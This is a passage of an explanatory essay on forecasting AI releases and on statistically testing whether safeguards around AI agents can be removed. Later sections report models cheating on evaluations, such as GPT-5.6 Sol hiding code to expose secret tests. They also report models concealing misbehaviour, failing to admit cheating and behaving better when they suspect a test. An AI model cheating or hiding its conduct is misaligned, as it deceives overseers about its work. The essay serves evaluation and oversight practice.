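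Altman also made two promises with dates. McKay reports in *OpenAI to Ease ChatGPT Safety Restrictions, Add Adult Content for Verified Users* that ChatGPT would get a more human-like personality within weeks and that verified adults could have erotic conversations from December. The second promise is the better test, because OpenAI could make a chatbot friendlier without lifting any restriction. According to *Altman Pushes Back on Moral Policing as ChatGPT Prepares Adult Mode*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Altman later called erotica "just one example" of the change and said OpenAI would still prohibit harmful content and give teenagers and users in distress stronger protection.

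OpenAI missed the December date. Divya (2025), in *OpenAI May Roll Out ChatGPT Adult Mode In 2026*, reports that the company was now aiming for the first quarter of 2026, provided it could reliably tell adults from minors, which it couldn't yet do. According to Telepolis.pl's *ChatGPT dla dorosłych ze szczegółami. Część osób będzie zawiedziona*, OpenAI's age estimates were at one point wrong in about 12 per cent of cases, and up to 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. If the same error rate applied to minors, up to 12 million of them could have passed as adults. OpenAI's advisers had warned in January that the feature might encourage unhealthy emotional attachment.

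On 26 March 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had put the plan on hold indefinitely (*OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition from staff, investors and advisors. OpenAI said it first wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that there was still no launch date.

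Altman was wrong that OpenAI would allow erotica from December. That one failed example doesn't prove that OpenAI relaxed nothing else, and his broader claim, that it could relax restrictions in "most cases", is too vague to score. The stricter limits for teenagers don't count against him, since he had promised to protect them. The warnings and 24-hour suspensions that OpenAI introduced in November for users who try to generate sexual material involving children don't count against him either (*OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*, The Indian Express). To score "most cases", someone would need a list of the restrictions that applied in October 2025 and a count of those that OpenAI later lifted.

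"Safely" is even harder to judge. In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. These are allegations, and some may concern conversations from before Altman's post. He could have made the claim testable by naming a measure, such as a minimum score that ChatGPT would maintain on a mental health test for a year, or a rate of harmful answers that an outside organisation would check.

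His promise also depended on several uncertain steps. Suppose he had thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the age check would be good enough by December, and an 80 per cent chance that OpenAI would go ahead if it was. The chance of a December launch would then have been 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, much lower than a confident announcement suggests. Anyone who predicts that one safeguard can be removed because another will replace it should separately estimate the chance that the replacement will be ready.

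### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score measures how close a forecaster's probabilities were to what happened. For each forecast, it takes

(p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average over all the forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Suppose someone had made these three forecasts about Mythos on 1 April 2026:

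| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces an early-access programme for outside organisations by 30 April | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| Every Max subscriber can use the model by 31 May | 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
| The first public version has classifiers that block some cybersecurity requests | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 |

The average is 0.54 ÷ 3 = 0.18. Someone who claimed to know nothing and always said 0.5 would have scored 0.25, so this forecaster did better.

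Forecasters can expect the best score, which is the lowest, by stating what they actually believe. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 0.7 can expect a score of 0.21, and one who says 0.5 will get 0.25. A commentator who exaggerates and says 1.0 gains attention by sounding certain but can expect a worse score of 0.30.

Three forecasts prove very little, though. If the public version had come without classifiers, the same forecaster would have scored about 0.45 instead of 0.18. If all three events had been coin tosses, these probabilities would still have scored better than 0.25 in three of the eight possible combinations of outcomes. Forecasts about a single release also tend to fail together, because one delay can make several of them wrong. It takes dozens of forecasts, preferably about different releases and companies, to distinguish skill from luck.

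A score of 0.25 is also easy to beat on easy questions. After April 2026, anyone could have predicted that Anthropic's next Mythos-class model would have some restrictions. A more informative test compares two forecasters on the same questions, or a forecaster with a market such as Manifold's.

Jones reportedly thought it likely that Mythos would at first be available only on the Max plan. This prediction can't receive a Brier score because "likely" isn't a numerical probability. If it meant 60 per cent, his squared error was 0.36, and if it meant 90 per cent, it was 0.81. Any score would therefore depend more on the number the judge chose than on what Jones said.

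### What to check before a release

Before the next release, a reader can check how much of a claim rests on a leak. The March 2026 leak was accurate about Mythos in important respects, and Anthropic acknowledged to reporters that it was developing the model and that the model posed a cybersecurity risk. But Jones's expectations about subscription plans and prompts were his own inferences. The acknowledged risk was a better clue about access, because a company worried about cyberattacks was unlikely to start by selling the model to anyone who could pay $200.

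The test results in the current model's system card give a starting point for forecasting the next model's results. In Anthropic's sandbox test, for example, the rate fell from 39 per cent with Mythos 5 to 21 per cent with Mythos 5.1. A forecaster who expected the same proportional drop would have predicted about 11 per cent for Mythos 5.2, far above the actual 3.1 per cent. A past trend is better than nothing, but this forecaster should have allowed for a wide range of results.

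A system card's general reassurances deserve more caution. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview for relying on relatively weak experimental evidence about whether the model was capable of covert sabotage. The report cited exercises in which auditors look for hidden misbehaviour in a model, but these had failed to expose a test model of similar ability that was built to misbehave. Anthropic also warns that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often suspect they are being tested than other recent Claude models do, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

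Early reviews can help, but the terms of the reviewer's access matter. Lenny's Newsletter's *Claude Fable 5 review* discloses that its reviewer had access to the model before launch, and its title mentions what the model gets "very wrong", so early access doesn't rule out criticism. Still, a developer chooses its testers and may prefer people likely to be enthusiastic. A review is also more useful if the testers used the version that customers will get, with its classifiers switched on, and tried it on the same kind of work for more than a few days.

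A developer's warnings about its own product deserve more weight than its praise. At the launch of Fable 5, an Anthropic representative told Fortune (2026) that "there might be some benign requests that end up being blocked initially". The warning went against the company's commercial interest, and it understated the problem.

The speaker's earlier predictions are harder to check than they seem, because people remember successes more easily than failures. Jones could truthfully tell new listeners that he foresaw shorter prompts months before Anthropic cut its own, without mentioning the Max plan. Cherny's admission that he misjudged the future of Claude Code's text window is useful partly because speakers rarely volunteer such mistakes.

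If 100 commentators each make three predictions that have an even chance of coming true, about 12 will get all three right by luck. Those 12 will attract new followers, who are unlikely to look for the other 88. Guarding against this requires recording everything a commentator predicts when they predict it, including the vague parts, and scoring the whole list later.

A company can score forecasts made by its own staff. Before each change of model, the billing company's engineers could write down five forecasts, such as a 90 per cent chance that the agent will guess no column names in 200 test queries after the line forbidding guesses is removed. With four changes of model a year, the company would have 20 scored forecasts after the first year and some idea of whose judgement to trust when an engineer next proposes to delete a guardrail.

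## Testing after release whether a safeguard can go

Once a new model is out, the billing company can test its engineers' forecasts. Companies often switch to the new model and remove the safeguard at the same time, but the test has to separate these two changes.

### Four combinations instead of two

Suppose the company's agent has a planner, a separate step that writes a plan before the work begins. The company takes 1,000 past billing investigations and runs them on the old and the new model, each with and without the planner. It gets these success rates:

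| | Without planner | With planner | Planner's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 85% | 15 points |
| New model | 90% | 91% | 1 point |

To save time, a team might compare only the old model with the planner and the new model without it. If success rose from 85 to 90 per cent, the team would drop the planner. But if the new model could have reached 97 per cent with the planner, the team would lose 7 points without knowing it. This comparison can also make a useless planner look necessary. If the new model scored 83 per cent without it, the team would keep the planner, even if the new model scored lower still with it.

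The decision to remove the planner depends only on the new model's two results. The company needs the old model's results to learn whether the planner became unnecessary because the model improved. If the planner added only 1 point to the old model's score too, it never helped much. The old model's results also help to check the test. If engineers know from experience that the planner helped the old model, but the test shows no difference, the tasks are probably too easy or the scoring too crude.

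A planner that adds only 1 point is still worth keeping if it costs less than the failures it prevents. Suppose each failed investigation costs $20 of an engineer's time and the planner costs $0.40 per task. The planner saved $3 of engineer time per task with the old model but saves only $0.20 with the new one, so the company should drop it. It would have to add 2 points to break even.

Averages can hide the tasks on which a safeguard still helps. Anthropic's harness study found that the evaluator was unnecessary on work the model did reliably but useful on harder work. If the planner adds 10 points on the 100 hardest investigations and nothing on the other 900, its average value is still 1 point. The company should then keep the planner for the hard investigations, where it is worth $2 per investigation.

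### How large a loss to accept

The 1-point difference is only an estimate. With 1,000 tasks per arm (one combination of model and safeguard) and success near 90 per cent, the 95 per cent interval on a difference between two arms is about

±1.96 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000) = ±2.6 points

Removing the planner could therefore plausibly lower the success rate by 3.6 points or raise it by 1.6. A company with this result could truthfully report "no measurable loss", even though failures might have risen from 9 to 12.6 per cent.

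Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a cheaper treatment with an established one. As Axelsson (2025) explains in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two treatments work equally well, because the study may have been too small to detect one. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers avoid this mistake by deciding in advance on a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept in return for the new treatment's advantages. The new treatment passes only if the worst loss in the confidence interval is smaller than the margin.

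For the planner, the costs give a margin of $0.40 ÷ $20 = 2 points. The same measured loss can then lead to different decisions, depending on the number of tasks:

| Tasks per arm | Result without the planner | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 point worse | 1.6 better to 3.6 worse | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 1 point better | 3.4 better to 1.4 worse | Remove |
| 10,000 | 1 point worse | 0.2 to 1.8 worse | Remove |
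| 10,000 | 3 points worse | 2.2 to 3.8 worse | Keep |

With 10,000 tasks and a loss of 1 point, chance can't easily explain the difference. The planner probably helps, but it doesn't help enough to be worth keeping.

Even if the planner made no difference, the company would need about 3,500 tasks per arm to have an 80 per cent chance of passing this test. With a margin of 1 point, it would need about 14,000. It can use fewer if it runs the same tasks in both arms and compares the results task by task. Suppose both arms get the same result on 950 of 1,000 tasks, only the version with the planner succeeds on 30, and only the version without it succeeds on 20. The loss is still 1 point, but the interval shrinks to about ±1.4 points.

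A company that replaces a safeguard with a cheaper one needs a stricter margin. Axelsson describes a common guideline in drug research, which limits the margin to half the smallest plausible benefit of the established treatment over a placebo. If the clerk's check prevents at least 4 wrong refunds per 1,000, a classifier that replaces the clerk should let through no more than 2 extra. With a margin of 4, a classifier that did nothing might pass the test.

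Small losses can also add up over successive comparisons, which critics of these trials call biocreep. A company that removes five parts of its harness one after another, accepting up to 2 points each time, could lose 10 points without ever failing a test. To prevent this, it should compare every reduced version with the full harness as well as with the previous version.

Careless testing makes removal look safer than it is. If a configuration error switches off the planner in half the runs that should have used it, a real loss of 4 points will look like a loss of 2. In most trials, researchers who hope to find a difference have a reason to prevent such errors. Axelsson points out that in a non-inferiority trial, researchers usually hope to find no difference, so careless work favours the result they want.

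### Harms too rare to appear in a test

Success rates say little about rare harms, such as an agent deleting payment records. Suppose the agent deletes nothing in n test jobs. If its true rate of deletion is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n clean jobs, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

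Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even complications in their series of keyhole operations. A company that wants to claim a deletion rate below 1 in 1,000 needs 3,000 jobs without a deletion, and for 1 in 10,000 it needs 30,000. If one deletion occurs, it needs about 4,700 jobs in total, with no second deletion, to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000.

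A job counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed any harm it caused. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, how many patients it included and how long it followed them. If the company's checks detect half of all wrongful deletions, 3,000 apparently clean jobs support a claim that wrongful deletions occur in fewer than 1 in 500 jobs. A missing payment record might also go unnoticed until a customer disputes a bill months later.

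It takes far more data to show that removing a safeguard hasn't made a rare harm more common. If the rate rose from 1 to 2 deletions per 10,000 jobs, the company would need about 235,000 jobs with the safeguard and another 235,000 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. Most companies will have to settle for showing that the rate is below a ceiling, which they choose in advance according to how much harm they can tolerate.

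The rule of three also assumes that the jobs are independent, but real jobs often resemble each other. If 3,000 test jobs consist of 30 requests repeated 100 times, and the agent handles a given request the same way every time, the company has effectively run only 30 independent trials. Its ceiling is then about 1 in 10, not 1 in 1,000. Some errors also occur only in particular circumstances, such as the billing run at the end of the year, so 3,000 jobs from an ordinary week won't include them.

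Deliberate attacks break the assumption completely, because attackers repeat and share whatever works. An agent that resisted 3,000 known attacks may fail every time against a new one. When testers attack a safeguard, the company should record how much time and money they needed to get past it.

### When test results mislead

Developers prefer test tasks that a program can score. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this favours tidy problems over messy real work. He says internal data from OpenAI and Google show that agents there can handle only much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. Anthropic has not released comparable data.

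METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and describe the models' abilities as increasingly hard to measure. One task was to design new tests of AI models. METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Planners and human reviewers probably help most with open-ended work like this, so a company that tests only well-defined tasks is likely to underestimate how much they help.

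A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, which makes its safeguards look unnecessary. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it observed the model reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed these faults, because this suggested OpenAI would notice worse ones. METR might worry more about a future model that showed far fewer faults, since it could have learned to avoid detection.

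METR thinks nobody can rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems, which customers don't have. But a company can at least compare its test results with its own logs. If the agent tries to exceed its permissions in 1 of 1,000 test jobs and 10 of 1,000 real ones, the company shouldn't use the test to decide whether to remove a limit.

Models can also cheat on scored tasks. METR defines this as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, and its estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how it counted those attempts:

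| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that METR most needed. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

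The same choice could decide whether the billing company keeps its planner. Suppose that without the planner, the new model solves 84 per cent of the investigations honestly and cheats on another 6 per cent by finding a stored answer. With the planner, it solves 91 per cent honestly and never cheats. The planner adds 1 point if the company counts cheating as success, 7 points if it counts cheating as failure, and less than 2 points if it leaves those runs out. Counting cheating as failure is best here, because a new billing problem has no stored answer. The company should then remove the stored answers and rerun the test, since the model might have solved some of those cases honestly.

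All five models that AISI tested, including Sol, cheated in some of their 475 runs each, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent. The differences between these three are small enough to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They Cheat* (2026) reports that the models didn't reliably admit cheating when AISI asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. A company therefore has to check what the agent did rather than rely on asking it.

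Comparisons between suppliers are especially vulnerable to cheating. CheatBench, a test by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, gives Claude Opus 5.5 an 11 per cent probability of cheating, compared with 39 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 75 per cent for Gemini. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* quotes CheatBench co-author Mantas Mazeika, who says that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help. METR also believes that the wording of prompts affects how often models cheat. Deleting such an instruction could therefore raise a model's score by making it cheat more, and the company would conclude that the shorter prompt was better.

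A result can also become outdated when the supplier changes something, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Luna in October and Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier in August. If a supplier offers dated versions of a model, the company should stay with one. It should also record which model answered each request, because some requests to Fable models go to an older model.

The company can detect large changes by running the same 200 tasks every week. If the agent normally succeeds on 90 per cent of them, an alarm set to go off below 170 successes will do so by mistake in about 1 per cent of weeks. It will detect a fall to 80 per cent about 95 per cent of the time, but will usually miss a fall to 88 per cent.

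### Removing a safeguard in stages

The company starts by **replaying past incidents**. It takes jobs in which the safeguard once prevented an error and gives them to the new model without the safeguard, on a copy of the database. If the model repeats an old error, the safeguard stays. A clean result is weaker evidence for removing it. With 60 past incidents and no repeated errors, the model could still fail in up to about 5 per cent of such cases, and it could also make new kinds of errors that the replay doesn't test for.

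The copy of the program has to be from before anyone fixed the problem. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), warn that agents can use their tools to cheat on tests. In one widely used benchmark, agents have to fix old bugs in real software, and CAISI notes that an agent can look up a newer version of the code that already includes the fixes. The billing agent could do the same if its copy included the engineer's repair.

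If a safeguard also protects against attackers, the company should add new attacks to its tests at this stage. Cat Wu told Willison that Anthropic had hired several outside testers to attack auto mode with planted instructions and other malicious inputs.

**The safeguard can run without blocking.** The company now uses the new model for real work and records what the safeguard would have stopped. For example, each account correction takes effect immediately, and the clerk reviews it later that day and reverses any mistakes they find. The share of corrections in which the clerk finds an error directly estimates p × d, the error rate times the share of errors that the check catches, so the company doesn't have to estimate the two separately.

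The check costs $0.30 and an undetected error costs $500, so the check pays for itself if the clerk finds more than 6 errors per 10,000 corrections. Suppose the clerk finds 3 in 20,000. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about 4.4 per 10,000, which is still below 6, so the company can move to the next stage. The company should also plant a few errors to test whether the clerk still catches them, because people may check less carefully when nothing has to wait for their decision.

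This stage is suitable only if the company can undo mistakes in time or another safeguard would stop them. If neither is true, the company should leave the safeguard on and record what it blocks, although this won't show whether the agent would have corrected itself.

**Removing the safeguard for low-stakes work.** The company might stop checking a random selection of refunds under $50. If the clerks chose which refunds to check, they would probably keep the suspicious ones, and the trial would make small refunds look safer than they are. The company should also set the number of unchecked refunds in advance. With 1,000 of them, it can't pay out more than $50,000 even if every one is wrong. Setting the number also prevents an impatient manager from ending the trial on the first day that the results look good.

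A company can also test a change on its own staff first. Wu said Anthropic gives new features to its employees and some early customers, and releases them only if enough people use them and keep using them. That is a sensible way to test whether a feature is useful, but it doesn't show well whether a safeguard can go, because people may like an agent that never interrupts them and keep using it until it deletes something.

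**Decide what brings it back.** The company should write this down before it removes anything, because people who have got used to working without a check will find reasons not to restore it. For the billing agent, the list might be:

- the agent deletes a payment record or discloses a customer's data, even once
- random checks find significantly more than 6 errors per 10,000 corrections
- the weekly test falls below 170 successes
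- the supplier changes the model, or the company returns to an older one
- the agent gets new tools, larger amounts to handle or a new group of customers

One person should be responsible for watching these conditions and have the authority to restore the safeguard immediately. The company also has to keep the safeguard in working order. If the clerk has moved to another department and nobody remembers how the refund checks worked, restoring them could take weeks.

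### What not to test by removal

Some safeguards, most clearly misuse classifiers, are too dangerous to remove in live use, even for a trial. If a developer let a classifier run without blocking, attackers would receive the answers it is meant to withhold, and the developer couldn't take them back. Most of the resulting harm would happen elsewhere, so the developer might never hear of it. The developer can instead have testers attack the system in a closed environment, and can also review a sample of blocked requests to see how many were harmless.

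The same applies to permission limits that prevent irreversible or ruinous losses. The billing company can find out what its agent would do with full rights by granting them on a copy of the database that is filled with invented customers and has no connection to any real system.

Approval of rare, important decisions is also a bad candidate, because the company would learn too slowly. Suppose it restructures its live database 40 times a year and stops asking an engineer to approve the changes. After a year without an accident, the failure rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent by the rule of three, or nearly 3 accidents a year. Each approval takes the engineer perhaps an hour, so the company would have risked its customers' records to save about a week of work.

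Logs and monitoring should stay on throughout any trial, because without them the company can't tell whether removing another safeguard did harm. If monitoring is expensive, the company can test a cheaper monitor on the same jobs while the existing one keeps running, and count what each misses.
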